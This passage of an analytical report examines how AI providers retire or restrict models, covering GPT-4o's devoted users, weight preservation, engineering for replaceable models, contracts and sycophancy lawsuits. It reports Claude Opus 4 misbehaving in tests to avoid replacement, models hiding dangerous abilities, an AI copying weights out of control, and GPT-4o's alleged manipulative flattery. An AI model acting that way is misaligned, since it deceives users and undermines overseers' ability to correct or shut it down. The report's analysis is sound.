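In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organization that gets worse by leaving, which he called *exit*, or by staying and complaining, which he called *voice*. Voice becomes more attractive when leaving is difficult, and loyalty affects which response people choose.

Someone who uses GPT-4o to draft emails can switch to a competitor in minutes, but for someone attached to GPT-4o, the competitor doesn't have the companion they want. Lai argues that #keep4o users saw GPT-4o as inseparable from OpenAI's service, so the Soulmate users' strategy of recreating a companion elsewhere made no sense to them, and protest was the only option left. Wu's data seem to support this, since only 2.3% of the posts that could be classified were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o.

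A simpler explanation for the contrast with Soulmate is that GPT-4o's users had more reason to expect protest to work, whatever they believed the model was. Soulmate was closing, so its users had little hope of keeping it open. OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for API customers, and after August 2025 users knew that the company had restored the model once already. Both explanations could be true, and the posts don't show which mattered more.

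The #keep4o posts also do not show that most dissatisfied users stayed, because the hashtag attracts people who chose to protest. Someone who quietly moved to Gemini would have little reason to use it. Some users partly left by building their own versions of GPT-4o through the API.

If exit and voice do explain how attached users behave, a provider that wants to withdraw a dangerous model can't count on those users to leave on their own beforehand. They would be among the last to leave and the most likely to object publicly.

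### How common is attachment?

Hashtag studies can't show how common attachment is. Surveys are better for this, but their answers depend heavily on the question.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of 1,000 such users, 38% agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI. This implies that about 10% of American adults online would feel such a loss (0.27 × 0.38).

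Shimabukuro (2026) objects that the survey counts people who use AI only for amusement. Shimabukuro cites a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, which found that 10% of Americans use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, the figure was one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). But someone can get advice from a chatbot without being attached to it.

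Among the 1,000 users in the Elon survey, 24% said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, and 36% said they wouldn't miss it at all. Both questions were about losing AI altogether. Nearly half of these users regularly used more than one bot or personality, so many might adapt fairly easily to losing one model. The number of people who would grieve for a particular model is probably well below 10% of adults online, but we can't tell from these surveys how far below.

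### How long does distress last, and does it do clinical harm?

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence across many events. It compares the language in related Reddit communities before and after 30 changes or closures on 19 platforms, using other communities to account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately afterwards. Several of these increases were larger when the change took away more of what sustained the relationship, or when the company offered less help with the transition.

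This is stronger evidence than a single protest, but it probably overstates the effect of a typical change. Do and colleagues included a change only if users lost access completely or it had already provoked a documented negative reaction. They also measured the language of whole communities and did not diagnose individuals. An increase could mean that regular members felt worse, or that distressed people who rarely posted had started posting more.

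A study that follows the same people over time could separate these explanations. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people, which bears on whether attachment is a sign of a flaw. But the study wasn't designed to measure what happens when a companion disappears. Only 439 people answered the second survey, and 108 of them had stopped using chatbots. Data on those who stopped by choice can't show how people react when a company withdraws a chatbot they still use.

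*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of users whose AI companions had changed or disappeared. Users reported depressive symptoms, isolation and distress at the separation, and the reviewers saw similarities to a breakup. They tentatively concluded that losing a companion may have a psychological impact, but noted that research hasn't established emotional dependence on AI companions as a clinical disorder. Some users may well have suffered clinical harm. To find out how many, researchers would need to assess the same people before a model's removal and again months later.

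## What can a provider do short of switching a model off?

A provider can limit who uses a model, how long they can use it, or which requests it answers. Most of these measures let people who depend on the model keep using it, which also leaves them exposed to its flaws. A provider can do better by sending risky requests to another model, if it can recognize them, or by restricting a model before many people depend on it.

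| Measure | Example | How far does it cut exposure to a flaw? | Whom does it spare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the model to new customers | OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 2026 | Hardly at all; it only stops exposure growing | All existing customers |
| Keep it for paying users | GPT-4o, August 2025 to February 2026 | Far fewer users, but perhaps the ones most at risk | Those who can pay |
| Give business accounts extra time | GPT-4o in custom GPTs, until April 3, 2026 | Only delays the removal | Businesses, for days or weeks |
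| Offer access on request | Claude Opus 3 on the API | A lot, if the provider screens applicants strictly | Those it accepts |
| Sell reserved capacity after shutdown | OpenAI, in some cases | Usually a lot, but one customer may serve many people | Customers with large budgets |
| Route risky conversations elsewhere | GPT-4o from September 2025 | Depends on how well the router recognizes them | Most people using it for work; fewer attached users |
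| Copy its tone into a successor | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | A lot, unless the tone is the flaw or the successor shares it | Some attached users |
| Restrict it to vetted users from the start | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A lot | Nearly everyone, because few come to depend on it |

### Closing a model to new customers

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it excluded organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can train new models until January 6, 2027, and OpenAI will keep running the fine-tuned models they already have until it shuts down the underlying models.

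Closing a model to new customers barely affects existing ones, but it does little about a flaw that somebody has already found. Everyone who was exposed to the flaw stays exposed, and a criminal with an account keeps it. The measure is more useful when a provider suspects a problem but isn't sure, because the provider will have fewer customers to move if the suspicion turns out to be right.

In early 2026, Anthropic defined a deprecated model as one closed to new customers. By November, it described such a model only as working but no longer recommended. If Anthropic now also lets new customers use deprecated models, one could start building on a Claude model less than 60 days before its retirement.

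### Keeping a model for paying users

*Legacy access* means some users can keep using an older model after it stops being the default. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, the cheapest plan that included it cost $20 a month. After OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1 that November, it kept the older GPT-5 models in a legacy menu for three months, according to PhoneArena's *OpenAI has learned from its mistakes*.

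Companies that offer other companies' models can also keep a model for some customers after removing it for others. On September 1, 2026, GitHub removed Claude Sonnet 4.6 from most of Copilot, its coding assistant, but kept it for individual subscribers on annual plans (GitHub, 2026). GitHub didn't explain the exception, but presumably it didn't want to take a model away from people who had paid for a year.

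Legacy access can leave a model with the users who are most attached to it. People who don't much care which model they use won't pay for an old one or look for it in a menu. If a flaw mainly harms attached users, the provider can therefore move most users off the model without preventing most of the harm.

Suppose a million people use a model that sometimes encourages delusions. It seriously harms 1 in 100 of its 20,000 most attached users and 1 in 10,000 of the rest, for a total of 298 people. The provider then limits the model to paying users, and 15,000 of the most attached users and 35,000 of the others keep it. The number of users falls by 95%, but the model still harms about 154 people, roughly half as many as before. These figures are invented, and the result depends on how concentrated the harm is.

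Legacy access has some safety advantages, since a provider can warn and monitor 50,000 people more easily than a million. But the provider also earns money from these users, which gives it a reason to keep the model running, and a $20 monthly fee won't deter someone who wants the model for a serious crime.

### Extra time for business accounts

Business customers of ChatGPT often keep access to retiring models longer than individuals do. Besides the extra seven weeks with GPT-4o in custom GPTs, OpenAI let Enterprise customers keep GPT-5 until February 19, 2026, six days after removing it for most other users. Enterprise and education customers can also turn on some older models temporarily while they update custom GPTs or finish projects, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

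The risk of giving some accounts more time with a model depends on the model's flaw. A model that flatters lonely people will probably do less harm in an office than in private use, but one that writes insecure code could do most of its harm in the accounts that got more time.

### Access on request and reserved capacity

A provider can require users to apply for access to a model and say what they want it for. It could then give a flawed model to researchers studying the flaw and refuse everyone else. Screening takes time, so it wouldn't help a business whose software had just stopped working. It also protects nobody if the provider accepts almost everyone. Anthropic intends to grant API access to Claude Opus 3 "liberally", which is reasonable for a model it is keeping because people like it, but would be a poor policy for a dangerous one.

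With reserved capacity, a customer pays for machines set aside for the old model, whether or not the customer fully uses them. This addresses the provider's main reason for routine retirement, which is the cost of running a model that few people use.

The provider knows each of these customers and can contact them quickly if it finds a flaw. But even a few customers can serve many people. If one runs a popular companion app on the old model, the flaw could reach millions.

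### Sending risky conversations to another model

Routing lets a provider keep a model in service while another model handles the conversations in which the first is most likely to do harm. OpenAI added routing to GPT-4o more than a year after releasing the model. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), Anthropic built routing into Claude Fable 5 from the start, with the older Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback.

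The provider has to decide how sensitive to make the router, because a more sensitive one misses fewer dangers but needlessly interrupts more people. Suppose 10,000 out of a million conversations are risky, and the router catches 90% of them but also diverts 2% of the harmless ones by mistake. The flawed model still handles 1,000 risky conversations, and the router diverts 19,800 harmless ones, which make up more than two-thirds of all the conversations it diverts.

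Someone drafting emails may never notice the switch to another model. For an attached user, though, the companion may change mid-conversation, perhaps when they are distressed, because the router is triggered by signs of distress. The switch may be safer for the user, but it can also feel like a small version of losing the model.

Routing works best when the danger is visible in a single conversation, as with a request for help making a weapon. It works less well for harm that builds up over months of ordinary chat, because each conversation may look safe. It also fails if the fallback model shares the flaw, or if the flawed model is deceptive and does harm in conversations that seem harmless.

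### Copying the old model's tone into its successor

A provider can retire a model and try to keep what people liked about it in its successors. OpenAI tried this with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let users choose how often answers included emojis.

Giving the new model a setting that imitates the old one's tone is an attractive compromise if the old model's flaw has nothing to do with its tone, because the provider can remove the flaw and keep the warmth. But sometimes the two are hard to separate. If users enjoy a model partly because it flatters them, as GPT-4o did after its April 2025 update, a successor that copied everything they liked would also copy the flattery. A tone setting also doesn't recreate a particular character, so it is likely to satisfy people who miss a warm style more than people who miss a companion.

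If the copy succeeds, people may come to depend on the successor. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, about four months after releasing it. In *Restore 5.1 in ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user who had built workflows around GPT-5.1's behavior asked OpenAI to bring the model back. Failing that, the user wanted paid legacy access or a stable snapshot, much as GPT-4o's defenders had. One post doesn't show how many people felt this way.

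### Restricting a model from the start

A provider can limit a model to selected users. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking ability. Instead, it gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. The model's successor, Mythos 5, was also available only through Glasswing when it launched in June. DW reported that OpenAI had received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

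Restricting a model to vetted organizations reduces exposure and prevents most dependence, because few businesses can build on the model and the public can't become attached to it. However, everyone else who could have used it safely has to go without it. The approach also relies on the vetted organizations' own security, which is why the company in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario rejected it.

A model is harder to restrict after release, as Anthropic found in June 2026. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic therefore shut off both models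 for all customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fable 5 didn't return until July 1, so American customers lost it for more than two weeks even though the order didn't cover them.

The government let Anthropic start redeploying Mythos 5 a few days before it lifted the controls on both models, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). This may have been easier because Mythos 5 had a small, known group of users. A provider that wants to withdraw a model from only some users has to collect the information needed to tell them apart beforehand, which reduces their privacy.

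### Anthropic's commitments on retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic made two main commitments about the models it retires. It will keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of later models it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and record any preferences it expresses about future models, though it doesn't promise to act on them.

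Anthropic wanted to reduce the downsides of retirement for users, researchers and possibly the models themselves. It was also concerned about safety, because Claude Opus 4 sometimes misbehaved in fictional test scenarios when it had no other way to avoid being replaced.

Anthropic tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers about its retirement were generally neutral, but they included requests to standardize the interviews and give more support to users who valued a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a help page for those users. Such help may be worthwhile, since Do and colleagues found that some signs of distress rose more when a company did less to ease the transition.

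Storing a model's weights costs much less than running the model. The essay *Model weight preservation* asked three AI models to estimate preservation costs for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They estimated that storing one copy would cost under $100 a year, and that preserving all the hardware that runs the model would cost a million to a hundred million times as much. These are rough guesses, but they show why a company might readily promise to store a model and hesitate to keep it available.

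Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but all paying users of its Claude app can still choose the model, and developers can apply to use it through the API. Anthropic kept it available because many users and researchers found its character compelling, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In its retirement interview, the model expressed interest in sharing its "musings", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter for its essays. Staff review the essays before posting them but don't edit them.

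Anthropic continued to offer access to Opus 3 after retiring it, but said it wasn't committing to do the same for every later model. It doesn't seem to have announced similar access for any of them. Seven more models had reached their scheduled retirement dates by the end of November 2026: Haiku 3, Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic's list of retirements doesn't mention continued access for these models, but it doesn't mention it for Opus 3 either, so some private arrangements may exist.

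Some critics think Anthropic should do much more. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay written on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) argues that retirement disrespects models that are averse to it. Older Claude models express this aversion strongly and newer ones less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic.

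A simpler explanation is that Anthropic trained them to respond differently. It has said that part of the solution is to train models to relate to retirement more positively. Neither explanation shows whether the models have preferences that matter. Anthropic's interviews can't show this either, because, as the company acknowledges, the context of an interview can bias a model's answers.

### Should a provider keep the weights of a dangerous model?

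In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights could be reckless. Tests before release can miss dangerous abilities, he says, partly because a capable model may hide them. A company might therefore discover, months after releasing a model, that the model can help build biological weapons or improve itself. The company would need to shut the model down at once. If it kept the weights, somebody could steal them, or the model or another AI could copy them out of the company's control. Häggström concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in such a case, and that it shouldn't have made the promise because such a case is plausible.

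He accepts that old models are useful for research and takes the possibility of model welfare seriously. But he rejects preserving weights as a way to discourage models from resisting shutdown. He thinks a company that has to choose its policies to avoid provoking an AI should never have released that AI.

*Model weight preservation* finds the worry about theft and escape "fairly compelling" but considers the reply that an unbreakable promise to preserve weights might help people make deals with misaligned AI systems, which would have less to fear from cooperating. The essay doubts that anyone would believe an absolute promise and suggests that one with exceptions for safety would be more credible. It also questions whether an AI would care, since keeping a dead person's DNA doesn't keep that person alive, and an AI might see its stored weights the same way.

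A reader of Häggström's essay suggested a compromise in which the company would move the weights to a secure facility with no internet connection, let safety researchers study them there, and delete them on a fixed date. This would greatly reduce the risk of escape and help researchers learn what went wrong, although a determined thief might still get in. A company that had promised to keep the weights forever might also be slow to admit that deleting them was safer.

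Anthropic has since allowed for exceptions. In the constitution it uses to train Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it will preserve weights "except in extreme cases", such as a legal requirement to delete them. It doesn't mention dangerous abilities, but Häggström's scenario is surely extreme. Anthropic also says it will try to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist, which would mean trusting somebody else to guard them.

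For most flawed models, keeping the weights offline seems better than deleting them. The model harms nobody while it isn't running, and researchers may need it to find out whether its successors share the flaw. Deletion makes more sense if a thief could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Even then, it works only if the company can also delete every copy held by cloud platforms and customers, and if nobody has already stolen one.

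## How can software be built so that its model can be replaced?

A team can make a model easier to replace by keeping its name out of the program's code, checking shutdown dates automatically, testing possible replacements on real questions and having a second model ready. These measures make switching quicker, but somebody still has to decide to switch. In Kim's study, projects whose code could already work with several models switched about as late as the rest.

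### Keep the model's name in one place

The simplest measure is to put the model's name in a settings file or on the server, where a developer can change it without editing the program. In 94% of the migrations Kim studied, the name was in the source code instead. Kim thinks a single setting would have reduced most of these migrations to a one-line change.

Changing the model's name in the software isn't always enough, because a newer model may not accept the old one's settings. For example, Anthropic removed "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary, and two related settings from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026. A request that includes any of them gets an error. It therefore makes sense to store these settings next to the model's name, so that a developer changes them together.

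When the model name is a setting, someone can easily change it carelessly, so a team should test and review a new name as it would a change to the program.

### Check shutdown dates automatically

A script that runs every day can look up when each model is due to shut down. OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS all publish dates that software can read. AWS's *FoundationModelLifecycle*, for example, has separate fields for the date a model becomes "legacy" and the date it stops working.

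On Azure, a script that checks retirement dates can give much earlier warning than email. When a model becomes generally available, Microsoft normally sets its retirement date 18 months ahead, but it promises customers only 60 days' notice by email, or 30 days on its government cloud.

The script has to interpret a model's status correctly, because Microsoft uses "deprecated" in two senses. In its documentation, a "deprecated" model still works for existing customers. In its API, "Deprecated" means that the model has been retired, and "Deprecating" means that it still works. A script that waited for "Deprecated" would send its warning only after the model had been retired.

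Anthropic lets customers download a record of their usage by model and API key, which can reveal an old model in a forgotten project. But someone has to remember to download it. endoflife.date, a community-run website, publishes Claude's retirement dates in a form that software can read.

Developers can also search a project's files for outdated model names. PyPI's *llm-model-deprecation* describes a free tool that does this and can block a new release until developers fix the names. If the tool can't reach its online list of models, it uses a built-in one, which may not include recent announcements.

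Kim argues that a check like this would have prevented most of the late migrations. That seems optimistic, because a warning doesn't help if nobody maintains the project, and many of the late changes weren't repairs. A check that runs only when somebody edits the code will miss an application that nobody has touched for months, so it should also run on a schedule.

These checks can show which applications use the model, so the team knows where to start after an emergency withdrawal, but they can't provide advance notice of one.

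### Keep a test set from real use

A team that already has a set of test questions can start evaluating a replacement the day it learns that its model will be retired. The questions should come from real use, with private details removed. Badagi and colleagues warn that a model can top a coding benchmark and still break a financial company's formatting rules. They recommend running the tests continuously, because a provider can change a model without telling anyone.

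The test set should include questions that models get wrong. Verint took 200 questions from SQuAD, a public test, but stopped using them because the models made too few mistakes for the team to measure how well its automatic judge caught them. Casey and colleagues explain that people have to grade a sample of answers only once per test set, and Verint can then use the results to judge later models. This matters to Verint because it has over a dozen products that use language models and has to replace each model roughly once a year.

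The team should keep its own copies of the tests, the prompts and the old model's answers. OpenAI used to store reusable prompts for developers and offer a model-testing service called Evals. In June 2026 it announced that both would close on November 30 and told developers to move their prompts into their own code and their tests to another tool. A deployer that relied on these services had to replace them as well as its models.

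### What an abstraction layer hides

An *abstraction layer* is software between an application and its models. The application sends every request in one format, and the layer translates it into the format the chosen model needs. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source layer, supports over 100 providers.

Suppose an insurer has built an assistant on Claude and wants to try an OpenAI model. Its software's requests use a model name the insurer made up, "policy-assistant", and a line in the layer's settings connects that name to a real model. To switch models, the insurer changes that line, and the layer translates the rest of the request. The table shows some of the changes listed in LiteLLM's *v1/messages → /responses Parameter Mapping*. Tokens are the pieces of words that models read and write.

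| What the insurer's software sends | What OpenAI receives | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, labeled "system" | The same text, labeled "instructions" | Only the label |
| The conversation, as "messages" | A list of items, labeled "input" | The arrangement |
| A limit on the answer's length, "max_tokens" | "max_output_tokens" | Only the label |
| A budget of 6,000 tokens for reasoning | "Medium" reasoning effort | An exact budget becomes a rough level |
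| "top_k", which limits the choice of each next token | Nothing | The layer drops it without warning |

The translation layer works, but the assistant may behave differently with the new model. Suppose a customer asks whether a policy covers flood damage to a garden shed. Claude answers no and cites the exclusion, while the new model misses the exclusion and answers yes. Both answers are in the correct format, so the layer passes them on. Only a test with a known answer would reveal the mistake.

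A layer can also hide the loss of a feature. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a way to send requests written for OpenAI's models to Claude. This layer ignores most unsupported settings instead of returning an error. These include "strict", which makes a model's instructions to other software follow an exact format, and the request for word probabilities. An application that uses those probabilities to find uncertain cases and send them to a human would receive an empty field.

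Ding (2026), in *LLM-Rosetta*, argues that the main API formats differ mostly in how they label and arrange the same content. If a developer wrote a separate translator for every pair of *N* formats, the total would be:

number of translators = *N*(*N* − 1) / 2

Translating directly between each pair of ten formats would require 45 translators. Ding's software translates each format to and from a common one, so ten formats need only ten translators. All ten of Ding's tests between different formats succeeded, but some features had no equivalent in the other format. For example, converting a request from Anthropic's format to Google's loses Anthropic's instructions for *caching*, which avoids processing the same text repeatedly.

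Somebody also has to keep the translation code up to date. Argonne National Laboratory, a US research center, used Ding's software to replace about 2,000 lines of its own translation code, which hadn't kept up with changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. The new version went through 13 test releases, which exposed problems such as providers sending parts of an answer in different orders.

Developers of coding agents have taken both approaches. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven agents' source code, found that three used LiteLLM, while three others supported many providers through code their own developers wrote. Writing that code is more work, but it lets a team use features that a general-purpose layer might drop.

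### Why didn't layers make migrations punctual?

Kim found that only 3% of migrations were in code that already had an abstraction layer. Another 4% added one, and the remaining 93% just replaced the model's name. Of the migrations in code that already had a layer, 70% were late, compared with 72% of migrations without one.

The comparison is imprecise because only 115 migrations involved an existing layer, so the true share that were late could be from about 62% to 78%. Kim's search would also miss teams that keep the model's name on a server, and these teams may benefit most from a layer. The results therefore show that some projects with layers were late, but not that layers make no difference.

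The figures don't support Kim's conclusion that a layer makes the change smaller. Migrations with an existing layer involved a median of 4 files and 20 added lines, compared with 2 files and 8 lines for those without one. Projects that use layers are probably more complicated to begin with, so the difference doesn't show that layers make the work harder either.

A layer might not do much to help teams replace models on time. It saves developers from rewriting requests, but they still have to notice the announcement, choose a new model, test it and perhaps get it approved. For an application that only sends prompts, rewriting is a small job anyway. A team would probably gain more by making one person responsible for each model and setting a deadline several weeks before the shutdown.

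### Try the replacement on real traffic

Once a replacement passes the tests, the team can use *shadow testing*, sending it copies of some real requests while users still see the old model's answers. Copying 1% of Verint's 5.3 million monthly chats would produce 53,000 comparisons a month, about a thousand times the 51 questions in its test set. If both models cost the same, Verint's model bill would rise by about 1%.

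Software can check the format, length and speed of all 53,000 answers, but there are too many to grade by hand, so people can grade a sample. If the model operates other software, the copy must not be able to act, or a customer might receive two refunds. The company also needs permission to send customers' data to the second provider.

Next, the team can show the new model's answers to a small share of users and increase that share if nothing goes wrong. Customers with reserved capacity on Azure can run the old and new models side by side and move their traffic between them. If the team starts the switch before the old model is shut down, it can return to that model if it finds a problem.

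### Set a fallback and test it

A *fallback* is a second model that takes over when the first one fails. It helps more than any other measure in an emergency withdrawal because it works without advance warning. The team has to test it like any other replacement, since real customers will see its answers.

The main model and its fallback shouldn't be due to retire together. A deployer that used OpenAI's o3 with GPT-5 as its fallback would lose both on December 11, 2026. Using another company's model as the fallback avoids this problem and also protects against an outage that affects everything one company runs.

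The fallback model also needs the earlier conversation. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) interrupted 750 conversations and switched them to another provider. The second model recalled a fact from earlier in 99.2% of cases when their software forwarded the whole conversation, but almost never when it forwarded only the latest message.

Pandey and Singh work for a company that sells this kind of software, and they overstate how common the problem is. They present forwarding only the latest message as standard practice, but they also say that LiteLLM forwards the identical request, which would include any history the application had sent. Applications that rely on the first provider to store the history are still at risk.

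Even a complete history may not transfer perfectly to another model. Anthropic says that earlier models can't read the saved reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1, so its API drops that reasoning when an application falls back to one of them. If the switch happens during a long task, some of the working notes could be lost.

A fallback can also fail when too many requests reach it at once. When Pandey and Singh ran 100 conversations simultaneously, the software kept retrying at fixed intervals, exceeded the second provider's limit and was locked out. They fixed this by making each retry wait longer than the last and varying the waits randomly so that the retries didn't all arrive together. The problem could be worse after an emergency withdrawal, when thousands of businesses might turn to the same few alternatives. A business that couldn't tolerate an outage would need to reserve capacity in advance.

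Finally, the software should alert the team when the fallback takes over. Otherwise the fallback could hide a retirement for months, leaving the application without a backup. On Azure, a retired model returns the error code "410 Gone", so the software can detect that retrying won't help.

### What can a contract add?

A contract can give a customer more time or make it easier to leave, but standard terms offer little of either. OpenAI promises to email the customer if an update "materially reduces" what its service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement, with 30 days' written notice. ConductAtlas found the termination clause still in place in August 2026.

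This lets a customer leave but not keep the model. It's also unclear whether retiring one model counts as a material reduction if OpenAI offers a better one. AWS's general terms let it discontinue any Bedrock model at any time with notice, according to ConductAtlas, although AWS's separate lifecycle policy sets longer periods.

A large customer may be able to negotiate something better:

| Issue | What customers usually get | What a customer could ask for |
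|---|---|---|
| Notice | A period in a public policy, which the provider can change | The same period written into the contract |
| Access during a transition | Sometimes available for a fee | A fixed extension at an agreed price, unless the model is dangerous |
| Prompts and training examples | Whatever copies the customer has kept | A full export in a format other providers can use |
| Testing the successor | On Azure, about 90 days before retirement, or 30 with reserved capacity | Earlier access, especially if the product needs approval |
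| Withdrawal for safety | No compensation for indirect losses under OpenAI's terms | A refund of unused fees and help with moving to a safe model |

An export clause is particularly useful for fine-tuned models. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, so a deployer that wants to repeat the training will have to take its examples to another company.

Early access to the replacement is harder for a provider to promise. Microsoft chooses the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before a retirement, because an earlier choice might no longer be the best one by the time customers need it. A customer that needs more time can start testing any suitable model already available.

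Under standard terms, customers bear most of the cost of a sudden withdrawal. OpenAI excludes indirect damages, which would probably include many of the sales a business lost while its product was offline. ConductAtlas interprets Anthropic's terms as making customers bear the losses when Anthropic suspends their access, though it is less clear how that clause would apply if Anthropic withdrew a model from everyone. This is hard on customers, but a provider that had to pay for all their losses would have a strong reason to delay a necessary withdrawal. Refunding unused fees would cost the provider much less.

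Government buyers don't automatically get better terms: OpenAI uses the same termination clause in an agreement for US government purchases. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to guard against depending on one AI supplier, for instance by requiring that they can move their data and models elsewhere. In the EU, the Data Act requires cloud contracts to let customers switch providers with no more than two months' notice, and bans switching fees from January 12, 2027. Rules like these help customers leave, but they don't oblige a provider to keep an old model running.

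### Is a second model worth the cost?

Keeping two models ready for each product roughly doubles some of the work, because each model may need its own prompts, tests and approval, and each will eventually be retired. If models last about a year, a company with 12 products would face about 24 migrations a year instead of 12. This may be worthwhile for a hospital's diagnostic tool, but probably not for a tool that drafts emails, since its users can write their own if it is unavailable for a day.

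A team that wants to switch freely also has to avoid features that only one provider offers. For example, Anthropic's compatibility service doesn't support caching, which can save money when an application sends the same long document repeatedly. A sensible compromise is to use the common format for most requests and write separate code for the few special features that matter. If the layer fails, the application can lose access to both models at once.

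Having a second supplier also gives less protection if both suppliers' models have the same flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that each model has a 5% chance of an emergency withdrawal in a given year. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). But similar training methods could give both models the same weakness, or one technique for getting past safeguards could work on both. If the withdrawal of one model raised the other's chance of withdrawal to 40%, the chance of losing both would be 2% (0.05 × 0.40), eight times as high.

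A service that can't safely stop therefore needs a way to work without any AI model, such as passing questions to staff or searching documents by keyword. If Verint lost both models, for example, its service could answer every question with its standard "I don't know" response, and contact center staff would have to look up the answers themselves.

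## How should the harm of keeping a flawed model be weighed against the harm of removing it?

A provider deciding how quickly to remove a flawed model has to compare the harm the model would do in the meantime with the disruption that extra time would prevent. Rough figures may be enough to decide if the flaw does modest, steady damage, but not if it could cause a catastrophe. In that case, the provider should usually remove the model first and deal with the disruption afterward. Nobody has measured the total harm even for GPT-4o, a well-documented case of a popular model with a known flaw.

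### What was wrong with GPT-4o?

OpenAI has acknowledged some of GPT-4o's problems. It reversed the April 2025 update because the model had become too flattering. Wu recounts that the company later listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o among GPT-5's safety improvements. Neither acknowledgment shows how many people the model hurt.

The most serious claims come from lawsuits. On November 6, 2025, lawyers filed seven suits on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide, Fortune (2025) reported. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and dangerously sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree). In December, the estate of 83-year-old Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions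 and helped direct them at her before he killed her and himself, according to a second Fortune report (2025).

OpenAI disputes that its product caused such deaths. In an earlier case, over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, it told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used the chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI says the family's complaint quoted selectively from his chats.

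The cases are still going on. An order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026) brought many of them together in San Francisco, and Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* says they arose from GPT-4o. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That suit is probably the Adams case, because Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* describes a mentally unwell son.

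*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports thirteen more complaints on October 13 and 14, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and say the sycophancy of some of its models shows that it tries to make users dependent. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the private plaintiffs, alleges that ChatGPT led a 15-year-old to suicide and two other users into psychosis. It expects those three cases to join the San Francisco proceeding. On December 1, it was still unclear whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

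The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how dangerous GPT-4o was. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and some of them would have died by suicide or developed delusions whichever model they used. Some of the newer complaints may also concern other models. A provider deciding whether to remove a model needs to know how much more harm it does than its replacement would.

### Was its replacement safer?

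*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5 mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scripts of ten user messages each, eight about mental health and six about companionship. Running each script five times on each model produced 2,100 answers, which an AI judge scored from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5 mini | *p*-value |
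|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Boundaries | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |
| Weighted overall score | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | 0.582 |

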